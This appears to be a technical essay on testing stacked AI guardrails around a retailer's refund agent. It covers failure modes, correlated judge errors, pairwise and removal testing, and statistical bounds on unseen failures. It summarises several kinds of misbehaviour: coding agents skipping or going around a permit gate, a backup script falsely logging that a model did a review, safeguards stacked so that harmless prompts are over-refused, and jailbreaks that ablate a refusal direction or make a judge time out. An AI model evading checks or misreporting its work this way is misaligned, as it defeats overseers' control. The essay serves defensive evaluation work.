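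In a similar case, the model call for a weekly review failed, and a backup script collected leftover headings, presented them as the review and recorded that the model had done the work. The result looked plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks. The retailer could make the same mistake with a fail-operational design. If its backup rule writes "approved by judge" in the log, nobody can later tell which refunds the judge examined. The auditor should also trace what happens after a malformed reply, because the agent might read an error message and tell the customer that the refund is on its way.

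An accurate error message helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's message gateway, a quiet-hours filter suppressed both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. A monitor logged a warning without sending it, and a restart script reported success without checking that the gateway worked. Separately, a monitoring program stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it. Wu now sends alerts about the gateway by a route that does not depend on it.

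Alerts can also arrive without useful information. For two days Wu received the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" in place of an evening digest. The cause was a backup supplier's exhausted free quota, but three programs had relayed the error and each had dropped part of the explanation. The retailer can test for both problems by breaking the judge in its test system on a Sunday night, timing how long an employee takes to respond, and asking what they learned from the alert.

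### The price of failing closed

Suppose each refund has to pass ten checks, and each check is available 99.9% of the time and fails independently of the others. If all ten fail closed, the retailer can pay refunds only while all ten are working:

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

Refunds are available about 99.0% of the time. Each check is down for just under nine hours a year, but refunds stop for about 87 hours. Working checks also block some good refunds by mistake. If the checks all depend on one supplier and fail only together, refunds stop for only those nine hours.

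If the guardrails fail open, the system keeps running during the 87 hours with at least one check missing. This may add little risk if outages are random. A judge that misses 7% of bad refunds while running, and is down 0.1% of the time, lets through about 7.1% overall. But a thief may be able to cause the failure, for instance by sending an email so long that the judge runs out of time. Nearly all of that thief's refunds would then go unchecked.

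*Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a guardrail that failed in both directions. Meiklejohn develops Zabriskie, an app where people chat about live concerts, with the help of coding agents. To slow the agents down, he required every code change to have a permit, a file that stated the change's scope and risk and pointed to evidence that its tests had passed. Over three weeks, agents skipped, broke or went around the permit nine times.

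Several of his repairs were only firmer instructions. Another was a check on the programmer's own machine, which ran only if someone had installed it. A later repair stopped everyone from submitting changes. Each attempt regenerated the evidence file, and the check then rejected the attempt because a file had changed.

After the gate began working as designed, it approved a change that made every page of the app blank. The change had a valid permit and had passed the tests, but the tests checked only the loading screen, and the page crashed after loading. The app went down during a concert. Restoring the old version the normal way would have required another code change to pass the permit gate and the automated tests, and Meiklejohn did not have ten minutes to wait. He rolled back three releases directly through Railway, the hosting company. He later added a test that fails when a page crashes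 this way.

The outage was short because Meiklejohn could bypass his own gate. An operator should plan a bypass in advance, restrict who can use it, and allow it only to restore a version that has already worked. The bypass should also leave a record, since an agent or an attacker could use it to avoid the check.

In some systems, stopping is itself dangerous. A robot arm that freezes when its guardrail crashes might keep pressing on someone's hand. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a guardrail for robots controlled by language models. It fails closed for ordinary actions, but the operator can authorise a few emergency actions beforehand, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or calling for help. Each is available only under narrow conditions. If the guardrail crashes, the robot's controller must not simply execute the model's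 raw command.

For the retailer, an emergency action might be cancelling a payment before it is sent. If the judge also checks cancellations and fails closed, an outage could prevent the agent from stopping a theft. The list of emergency actions should be short, because the usual guardrail does not check them.

### Fail-closed alignment

Researchers have applied the same idea to a model's own refusals. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary safety training leaves a model with a single point of failure. As a model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, or vector. Subtracting the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts gives a "refusal direction", *r*. To remove this direction from the model's activity *h*, the researchers subtract the part of *h* that lies along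 it:

h′ = h − (h · r / ‖r‖²) r

With the refusal direction alone removed, four models gave harmful answers to between 60% and 92% of harmful requests. Six jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, all weakened this direction, by up to 83%. Coalson and Hong therefore describe ordinary refusal training as fail-open.

To fix this, they train the model to refuse in several independent ways. They search for a refusal direction, block it, and train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts without it. They then find the direction the model now relies on, block both, and train again, for ten rounds in total. Throughout, they train the model to stay close to its original behaviour on 4,700 harmless prompts. The table gives the average success rate of the six jailbreaks, and the share of 50 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests each model answered, before and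 after this training.

| Model | Jailbreak success before | After | Harmless requests answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 14.2% | 1.0% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama3 8B | 10.9% | 0.5% | 98% | 92% |
| Gemma2 2B | 40.9% | 1.1% | 98% | 88% |
| Gemma2 9B | 47.5% | 4.6% | 100% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% | 1.1% | 94% | 96% |

Across the five models, jailbreaks succeeded against the new method 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1% for the best existing method, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The new method had a clearer advantage on harmless requests. Averaged over a set of suspicious-sounding requests and a set of ordinary ones, its models answered 88.5%, compared with 77.6% for the rival method and about 95% for the untreated models. One attack, which reverses the word order, still succeeded against Gemma2 9B 21.5% of the time.

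The evidence for independent pathways is good but incomplete. In Llama3 8B, removing all ten directions found during training raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. When training instead blocked only the latest direction in each round, removing all ten raised the rate to 97%. However, a fresh search of the finished Llama3 model found another direction whose removal produced harmful answers 17% of the time. An automated judge identified the harmful answers, and the tests did not include models trained to reason before answering, which may refuse through different internal mechanisms.

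"Fail-closed" means something different here than in the payment service. The method adds redundant refusal pathways, so the model can still refuse if one is lost. If an attack suppresses all of them, the model answers, because the method doesn't block answers that lack a verdict. The method is also a training patch, so an operator that adopts it has to retest the model broadly and still needs to decide what its external guardrails should do when they fail.

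### Choosing what happens for each action

One setting for the whole system is usually too crude, because the cost of a mistake differs between actions. Let *p* be the share of bad cases among those the guardrail fails to judge, *L* the loss from letting a bad case through, and *D* the cost of delaying a good one. Failing open costs pL per case on average, and failing closed costs (1 − p)D. Failing closed is therefore cheaper when

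p > D / (L + D).

If a bad refund costs the retailer €150 and delaying a good one costs €1, failing open (paying refunds the judge hasn't checked) is cheaper when fewer than about 0.7% of those refunds are bad. That is the case if one refund in a thousand is bad and outages are random. But if thieves can make the judge fail, the share of bad refunds among the unchecked ones may be far above 0.7%, even though it remains low overall.

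Reversibility affects *L*, since a payment that the retailer can recover costs it less. For severe and irreversible harm, an average is a poor guide, because *p* is hard to estimate and the operator may not survive one bad outcome. The guardrail should then fail closed unless delay is itself dangerous. For the retailer, these considerations might lead to the following choices:

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can the retailer undo it? | If the guardrail fails |
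|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about opening hours | Minor | Yes | Fail open and review the answer later |
| Refund up to €50 to the account that paid | Minor | Often | Fail-operational: a rule in code checks the account and amount |
| Change a delivery address | Moderate | Until the parcel leaves | Fail-operational: record the change but hold the parcel |
| Refund to a new account | Serious | Rarely | Fail closed until the judge returns or a person approves |
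| Delete a customer's records | Serious | Perhaps not | Fail closed |
| Cancel a payment that has not left | Minor | Yes, by paying again | Go ahead as a pre-authorised emergency action |

The retailer should record this choice in its inventory of patches, with the date of the last sabotage test that confirmed it. A new version of the judge, the payment service or the software connecting them is a reason to repeat the test.

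## Testing the guardrails together as one system

The retailer can now test each guardrail separately, both working and broken, but a real refund has to pass all of them. Operators usually justify a stack by multiplying the miss rates. If one guardrail misses 10% of bad refunds and another misses 10% of what remains, only 1% gets through. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example with ten safety measures that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they all failed in exactly the same cases, the combined failure rate would be 10%, the same as for a single measure.

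### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two guardrails that see the same cases. The share of bad cases that both miss is

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)),

a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, take as the starting point for measuring stacks. The symbol ρ is the correlation between the two guardrails' misses. It is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. With two miss rates of 10.5%, the joint miss rate is 1.1% when ρ is 0, 5.8% when ρ is 0.5, and 10.5% when ρ is 1.

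Software engineers learned in the 1980s that separately written versions of a program do not necessarily fail independently. Some had hoped to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write several versions of each. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such versions will fail together if some cases are harder than others. Knight and Leveson then tested the assumption of independence and found that it did not hold. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) recounts this history.

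Suppose one bad refund in ten is hard to recognise. A judge misses 60% of the hard ones and 5% of the rest, or 10.5% overall. The retailer adds a second judge with the same miss rates, and on any particular refund the two make their mistakes independently. Both miss 36% of the hard refunds and 0.25% of the others, or 3.8% overall. That is more than three times the 1.1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, even though neither judge influences the other.

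Littlewood and Miller later modelled software versions developed by deliberately different methods. If the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the joint miss rate can be lower than the product of the individual miss rates. An operator should therefore look for guardrails that tend to miss different cases.

### Two judges, or a judge and a rule

Yang measured this on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a cloud setting. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions that should be blocked. The stack contained 174 coded rules that search each action's text for dangerous patterns, and four judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

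| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.3 |
| Code rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.1 |

The last column is Yang's measure of what a stack is worth. It gives the number of independent layers, each with the stack's average miss rate, that would produce the measured result. For two guardrails the formula is

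n = ln P / ln √(p₁p₂).

For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Two independent guardrails score 2, and two with equal miss rates that miss exactly the same cases score 1. With unequal miss rates, the minimum is somewhat above 1. The second judge therefore contributed about a third of what it would have if the two judges' misses were independent.

The other pairs followed the same pattern. Every pair of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, and every pairing of the rules with a judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. Using a second judge from a different company made little difference. Pairs that included a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, scored between 1.3 and 1.4.

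This is good evidence that judges overlap, but the evidence that rules and judges are independent is weaker. With only seven joint misses, the true joint miss rate could be from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and Yang's formal test failed to establish independence. On another team's set of risky commands, where every guardrail missed most cases, the pairs of rules and a judge were only about midway between full overlap and independence. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the guardrails. For part of the run, the supplier served a version of one judge that Yang had not requested, but a rerun with fixed versions gave the same contrast.

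In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a similar overlap in a different task. Nine models from seven developers judged how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A panel of k judges with an average error correlation of ρ is worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, so nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

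Kohli's panel decides by majority, but any one guardrail can stop a refund, so the 2.2 figure does not apply directly to a stack of guardrails. It still suggests that an auditor should not be very reassured when several judges agree.

### What an extra guardrail contributes

A guardrail's own miss rate can be a poor guide to its value in a stack. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services to the code rules. The pack caught 19 more bad actions, which lowered the code rules' miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. At least three of the four judges had already caught each of those actions, so the pack added nothing to any stack that contained three of the judges.

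A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the bad actions on its own, but it still caught two or three that a given set of three judges had failed to stop. The full set of 174 rules caught between 17 and 28 such actions, depending on which three judges were used, and a fourth judge caught between 0 and 13.

A guardrail has to catch bad actions as well as be independent of the other guardrails. The rules missed only about 6% of bad actions in the two collections that Yang's project had used to tune or extend them. In a third collection, which covered cloud access, software supply chains and other subjects outside the rules' scope, they missed 46 of 87 (52.9%). Even a fully independent guardrail with that miss rate would let through about half of the bad actions the judge misses.

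The results also depend on how the auditor counts cases that a guardrail sends to a person for review. OpenAI's judge sent 47 of the 560 bad actions for review. If a review counts as a catch, as it does in the table above, the judge's miss rate is 1.4%, the lowest of the four. If only a block counts, its miss rate is 9.8%, which is ordinary. By Yang's count, this choice reversed five conclusions. For example, the judge seemed to catch 21 bad actions that the other three missed, but it blocked only 13 of them and sent the other 8 for review.

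Yang had no human reviewers to test, so reports every result both ways. The retailer's auditor can tell which way to count, because the tests of the staff queue show what happens to a waiting refund. If the payment service releases the refund unreviewed, the auditor should count it as a miss.

### When guardrails change what the others see

Yang gave every guardrail the same fixed actions. In a running system, one guardrail may alter the text that reaches the next, or the way the model answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an older open model. The safeguards included prompt filters, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote among the answers. An automated attacker adapted its prompts to each defence it faced.

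The guard model alone reduced the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, so the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. To predict how often the attacker would beat those six together, they counted the harmful requests on which it had beaten every one of them separately. To predict how many harmless prompts the system would refuse with all seven safeguards, they counted those that at least one safeguard had caused it to refuse.

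| Measure | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded, six safeguards | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Harmless prompts refused, seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

The best of the six let through 64.7% by itself. Stacking them did help, but by 7.4 percentage points instead of the predicted 17.4.

Part of that shortfall may be due to chance, because the attacker searches at random. Repeated searches against the unprotected model succeeded on somewhat different requests, with a correlation of 0.62. The prediction includes a request only if all six separate searches succeeded, so one search that fails by chance excludes it.

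This cannot explain the refusals of harmless prompts, because those tests involved no search. With all the safeguards running, the model refused 23 of 100 harmless prompts that it accepted with any one safeguard running alone, so testing each safeguard separately could not have revealed these refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute them to interactions between safeguards that change how the model generates its answer. With all the safeguards running, the model also refused 398 of another 400 harmless prompts.

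### The same guardrails around different models

A stack of guardrails also interacts with the model it protects. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a nuclear control room in which five AI agents operated the plant while an attacker sent them misleading messages. An attack succeeded if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core. It compared results with all ten optional guardrails on and all ten off.

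| Model used for all five agents | Attack success without the guardrails | With the guardrails | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.1% | 20.2% | −6.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.4% | 38.5% | +2.1 |

Each percentage comes from almost 290 sessions, so chance alone could easily produce a rise of 2.1 points. The two models differed much more when the plant started in its normal state and one of the agents acted as a safety advisor. The guardrails reduced attack success from 18.1% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4 mini, but attack success rose from 33.3% to 43.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. This was the most extreme configuration tested, and Lee and colleagues warn that they used a single random seed. Their results are decent evidence that the benefit of a stack of guardrails depends on the model, but weak evidence that the guardrails made Claude Haiku 4.5 less safe.

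Judging by the logs, one reason may be the safety advisor, which ran on the same model as the other agents. It approved many requests from attackers posing as someone in authority when it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but vetoed them when it ran on GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers also suspect that Claude Haiku 4.5 expressed more of its harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which the guardrails were not designed to classify. Both explanations are further reasons to retest the whole stack when a supplier replaces the agent's model.

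Lee and colleagues also replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against teams based on four different models. Fifty sessions defeated at least one team and none defeated all four. If the teams failed independently, each at its observed rate, about 55 sessions would defeat at least one team and almost none would defeat all four. The teams' failures seem to overlap much less than those of Yang's judges, but each team faced each session only once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between teams is luck.

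### More guardrails, more combinations

The retailer's three original patches form three pairs. Twenty guardrails would form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2) and have more than a million possible on/off combinations.

False blocks also accumulate. A bad refund gets through only if every guardrail misses it, but a single mistaken block stops an acceptable one. If 20 guardrails each block 1% of acceptable requests, and do so independently, the stack blocks

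1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

of them. If they all blocked the same requests, the figure would still be 1%. Overlap therefore raises the joint miss rate but lowers the combined false-block rate.

Some guardrails contradict each other. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) says that two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and at least one possible action meets the conditions of both. Suppose the retailer blocks refunds to any account that the customer has not confirmed after logging in. After complaints, it adds a rule that allows refunds to a new account if the old one is closed. If a customer whose old account is closed emails to request a refund to a new one without logging in, the first rule blocks the refund and the second allows it.

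VEPA is a guardrail that learns new rules from its mistakes. It describes each action in fixed fields, such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data, and writes each rule as conditions on those fields. A language model proposes changes to the rules. Before a change is accepted, an ordinary program checks whether any two opposing rules overlap and, if so, returns an example that both cover. Without this program, VEPA's final F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both misses and false blocks, fell by 0.13 from about 0.86. The program also rejects invalid rules, so undetected conflicts may not account for the whole fall.

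An operator cannot run such a check on instructions written in ordinary language, and models do not reliably resolve contradictions between them. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that no tested model followed even a two-level priority order in at least 95% of usable replies, although the levels were declared, and that few replies mentioned the conflict. Placing a policy after the competing instruction helped on some models, but a model that favours later text will also tend to favour planted instructions that appear later.

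*ConInstruct* (2025) found that some older models could identify contradictions very accurately when asked, but usually didn't mention them while doing a task. The retailer could therefore ask a model to search the system prompt for contradictions and have a person check the results. Exceptions need particular care because, in *SafePyramid* (2026), ten leading models and five guard models were far from reliable at applying written policies, especially when one rule depended on another.

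The order of the guardrails can matter too. Suppose the retailer adds a privacy filter that masks account numbers. If the filter runs before the refund judge, the judge compares two masked numbers and finds no difference, even though each guardrail would pass its own tests. Order can matter even when no guardrail edits anything, because a block may change what the agent tries next.

In NRT-Bench the guardrails run in a fixed order, and the simulator does not start if a guardrail that another depends on is missing. The lock that protects essential alarms runs after the safety advisor, so that nobody can silence one of these alarms by overriding the advisor's veto. The retailer could record the order and dependencies of its own guardrails in the inventory and treat a change to either as a patch.

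### Testing pairs

Nobody can test a million combinations, but testing every pair is manageable. In pairwise testing, the tester chooses a small set of configurations in which each pair of guardrails appears in all four states: both on, both off, and each on without the other. Three guardrails need four runs:

| Run | Refund cap | Refund judge | Rule on unconfirmed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | On | On |
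| 2 | On | Off | Off |
| 3 | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | Off | Off | On |

In every run, the retailer submits the same bad and acceptable refund requests to a copy of its system. If an acceptable request fails in run 1 but passes in the other three runs, the guardrails are probably interfering with each other. Testing twenty guardrails takes only eight runs if the tester chooses the configurations well.

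The retailer should also write test cases for each pair of guardrails that can apply to the same action, with at least one acceptable request and one bad request that involve both. With 190 pairs, this minimum comes to at most 380 cases, and probably far fewer, because many pairs never apply to the same action. For example, a filter on answers about opening hours has nothing to do with the refund cap.

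Pairwise testing misses faults that need three or more conditions at once. Wu found that every incident in his personal-assistant system came from a combination of parts, none of them complex. A tool he had added to keep scheduled jobs consistent with their declared settings itself caused three incidents. One fault required four conditions: the tool's audit could make changes, an entry used a short name, two formats did not match, and the tool was running live instead of in rehearsal mode. An operator should write tests of larger combinations by hand for its most dangerous actions.

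### Measuring what each guardrail adds

To find out whether a guardrail still earns its place, the auditor compares the stack with and without it:

1. Run every guardrail on the same cases and record each verdict, even if another guardrail has already blocked the action.
2. For each guardrail, count the bad actions that only it stops and the acceptable ones that only it blocks.
3. Switch it off in a test copy and rerun the complete system, because the other parts may behave differently without it.
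4. Switch off similar guardrails together.
5. Break the other guardrails one at a time and see what this one catches as a backup.
6. If it still adds nothing, run it in shadow mode for a fixed period, then remove it and keep the old version.

Suppose the retailer now has four guardrails that judge whether a refund is legitimate, and tests them on 400 bad refunds and 10,000 acceptable ones. Together, they miss five of the bad refunds.

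| Guardrail | Bad refunds caught | Caught by no other guardrail | Acceptable refunds that only it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on unconfirmed accounts | 340 | 17 | 14 |
| Refund judge | 353 | 9 | 21 |
| Second judge | 349 | 7 | 26 |
| Keyword filter for "new bank details" | 120 | 0 | 45 |

The keyword filter is the obvious candidate for retirement because it catches no bad refunds that the other guardrails miss, and it stops 45 honest customers. The period in shadow mode is needed because a sample of 400 bad refunds is too small to make this result conclusive. Even if 0.75% of bad refunds could be caught only by the filter, a sample of that size would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

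The judges show why the auditor needs the fourth step. Removing one judge would let through nine more bad refunds and removing the other would let through seven, so each may look dispensable. But both judges catch the same 39 other bad refunds, which the rule misses, so removing both judges would let through 55 more, not 16. An operator that retires several guardrails should remove them one at a time and repeat the measurements after each removal.

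The value of the second judge depends on how common bad refunds are. Among 100,000 refunds of which 100 are bad, it would stop about 1.75 bad refunds that the other guardrails miss, which saves about €260 at €150 each. It would also delay about 260 honest refunds that the other guardrails allow, which costs about €260 at €1 each. The retailer roughly breaks even before paying the supplier to run the judge.

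An operator may also want to suspend a guardrail that is often wrong, which VEPA does automatically. For each rule, it counts the later cases that supported the rule's decision, *s*, and those that contradicted it, *c*. It models the rule's error rate with the probability distribution Beta(α + c, β + s), where α and β represent the operator's prior assumptions. The rule may decide cases only while a cautious upper estimate of the error rate, taken from this distribution, stays below a limit.

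Suppose α and β are both 1, the upper estimate is the 95% point of the distribution, and the limit is 10%. A rule with 50 supporting cases and no contradictions has an upper estimate of about 5.7%, so it is active. Three contradictions would raise the estimate to about 14% and suspend the rule. VEPA keeps suspended rules on file, and further evidence can reactivate them. This procedure does not detect redundant rules, because a redundant rule may always be right. To address redundancy, VEPA's language model can propose deleting or merging rules that others already cover.

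### When apparent redundancy is worth keeping

A removal test covers only the cases in it. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often an automated attacker succeeded. When they repeated the measurements with a different automated attacker, which used far fewer attempts, the ranking of the safeguards changed.

| Safeguard | First attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
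| System prompt that encourages refusals | 75% | 7% |

An operator that had tested only against the first attacker would have kept the guard model and dropped the system prompt, even though the system prompt worked far better than the guard model against the second attacker. The drawback of the system prompt was that the model refused 39% of harmless prompts with it, compared with 8% without any safeguard. Still, the result is a good reason to run removal tests with several kinds of attack before retiring any safeguard.

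A redundant guardrail may also be useful when another one fails. Yang's cloud rules added nothing while three judges were running, but they need no outside server. If the judges' supplier had an outage, the cloud rules would catch 19 bad actions that the other rules miss. Counting catches also undervalues guardrails that limit damage, such as the retailer's €200 cap.

Every guardrail brings false blocks, running costs and interactions, and a redundant guardrail can hide the failure of another. Under his Sunset Law, Wu tries to retire an equivalent mechanism before adding a new one. Incidents became less frequent in the five weeks after he adopted it, although he cautions that other changes may explain this.

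Guardrails that work differently from the rest are the strongest candidates for keeping, since they are less likely to fail in the same cases as the others. Dung and Mai argue that, for this reason, a less reliable safety measure can deserve priority over a more reliable one. The retailer's rule on unconfirmed accounts is one such guardrail. It catches fewer bad refunds than either judge, but more that no other guardrail catches.

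The second judge works much like the first, so the retailer could keep it on standby and run it only when the first returns no verdict. The retailer would lose the seven catches that only the second judge made, but it would avoid nearly all of that judge's false blocks and could continue refunds while the first judge is down. The two judges should then come from different suppliers, so that one outage does not disable both. The retailer would enter "backup for the refund judge" in the inventory as the reason for keeping the second judge, and in its next sabotage test it would disable the first judge to check that the second takes over.

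## Estimating the failures no guardrail was written for

The retailer's auditor now knows a fair amount about refunds to strangers, but the next incident may not involve refunds. The agent might assure a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use, and no refund cap, judge or rule on bank accounts would stop it.

Partway through his study, Wu examined how well his own checks had prepared him for surprises. For each of his first 15 incidents, he asked whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught it, why not if they couldn't, and whether the checks he added afterwards block the same kind of failure.

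| Finding | Incidents, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| The earlier checks would have fully prevented it | 0 |
| The earlier checks gave a partial warning | 2 |
| The later checks block a recurrence, by a criterion of "at least half" | 13 |
| The earlier checks missed it because nobody had considered that aspect of the system | 12 |

Wu collected only failures that had got past every automated indicator, so the 15 could not include any failure that his checks had prevented. The zero is therefore weaker evidence against the checks than it seems. The 12 is more informative, because it means that more careful work on the existing checks would not have helped in most cases.

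A test built from an incident needs an input that caused the failure and a description of the wrong result. Nobody has either for a failure that hasn't happened. Variants of a known input help find only failures similar to the original, since twenty rewordings of the planted email would all still be about bank accounts. Yang's code rules missed over half of the bad actions in subjects outside their scope.

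### What a clean sample can show

The retailer can also look for failures without a list of them. Suppose it draws *n* conversations at random from live traffic, and staff read them for anything harmful and find nothing. As with repeated replays of one email, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ if a share *p* of all conversations is harmful. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

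(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n.

Here the bound covers every kind of failure the staff would recognise. With 300 clean conversations, the retailer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of conversations are harmful. If it handles 100,000 conversations a year, there could still be up to 1,000 harmful ones. To show that the rate is below one in a million, it would need about three million clean conversations.

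The bound also depends on assumptions that an auditor should check. The conversations must be independent, and 300 messages from 30 customers may provide little more information than 30 independent trials. The conversations must also resemble future traffic, and a sample from June may not resemble traffic at Christmas. The staff must recognise harmful conversations. If they notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 2%. The system must also stay the same, so strictly speaking, a new model or a substantial patch requires a new sample.

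### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is defensible, because it corresponds to about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But by the rule above, demonstrating it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

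The difficulty remains even when faults are repaired as testing finds them. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it was 1,054. Total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure had grown less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them removes less risk. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

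Littlewood and Strigini's argument about repairs applies directly to patches. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one. To be as confident after the repair as before the last failure, an operator must be confident that the repair added no such fault. They think the operator can gain that confidence only by running the software for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. A retailer that patches its agent every week never runs any one version for long.

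Faster computers have since made it practical to run millions of simulated trials. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini respond that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test environment is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is correct. They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can practically collect. Where the evidence falls short, they would rather have society openly accept a less demanding requirement than have engineers claim more than they can show.

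IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

OpenAI has calculated a bound of this kind for new types of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. After the release of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 sampled items of real traffic and found no new types. They assumed their audit would detect any new type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types. Under those assumptions, they could be 95% confident no new type occurred in more than 0.00286% of traffic, or about one item in 35,000.

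If the audit could recognise a new type from a single example, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about one in 233,000 on the rate of any one type. The evidence that it recognises new types even after ten appearances is thin, consisting mainly of the calculator-hacking case, which was a fairly common behaviour. A misbehaviour just below the audit's actual bound would still occur about 28,000 times in a billion messages.

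### Estimating the share of new kinds

An auditor may also want to know how likely it is that the next incident will be of a kind the operator has never seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised an estimate for this sort of question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines it as the fraction of samples that occur exactly once. If *N* is the number of incidents and *N₁* the number whose kind has appeared only once, then

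probability that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N.

To see why, take one incident off the list and check whether its kind appears among the rest. If it doesn't, that incident would have been a surprise to someone who knew only the others. Doing this for every incident gives N₁ surprises in N attempts. More formally, let pᵢ be the probability that an incident is of kind *i*. The expected value of N₁/N and the probability that the *N*th incident is of a new kind are then both equal to

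Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹.

Wu sorted his 22 incidents into five classes by how each failure escaped notice:

| Class | Mechanism | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A | The operating system or other environment behaves unexpectedly | 1 |
| B | The code relies on a wrong assumption about the live system | 4 |
| C | Part of the system suppresses an error or strips out its cause | 5 |
| D | A language model turns bad input into a plausible falsehood | 4 |
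| E | Someone omits an operational step, or a diagnostic tool is itself blocked | 8 |

Only class A has a single incident, so the estimate is 1/22. Taken at face value, this means about 4.5% of future incidents would belong to a new class.

That figure is uncertain. *A Natural Law of Succession* warns that the Good–Turing estimate performs poorly on small samples. With 22 incidents, the error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is at least 45 percentage points at 95% confidence. The result also depends on how Wu counted. Class A contains one incident and six smaller events. If each smaller event were counted as a separate incident, no class would have exactly one member and the estimate would be zero. Wu's procedure also made single-incident classes less likely, because he created or split a class only after two incidents in a row had failed to fit.

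The last nine incidents all fit the existing classes. This gives some support for a low figure, but it is also compatible with a true rate of up to 28% of incidents needing a new class.

The bigger problem is deciding what counts as a new kind. About 5% of incidents should belong to a new class. Yet in 12 of the 15 incidents that Wu audited (80%), the failure involved something nobody had thought to check. Both figures can be right, because a familiar class can contain unfamiliar failures. Class E, for example, includes a backup that the operating system blocked for 60 days and a daily job that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. A check that compares the schedule with the list of jobs would not catch the blocked backup. If each distinct form of failure counted as a kind, nearly all of Wu's incidents would be new.

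In an audit of guardrails, two failures should count as the same kind only if one guardrail could stop both. The 80% figure is closer to that definition, but it describes only failures that had already escaped the checks.

The estimate also assumes that incidents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but patches change the distribution. If the retailer patches each kind of failure perfectly after its first occurrence, no kind can occur twice, and the estimate rises to 100%. That would be correct, since every later incident would be new, but there might be very few of them. Because a high share of new kinds can mean that the patches work, an auditor also needs the number of incidents per 100,000 conversations.

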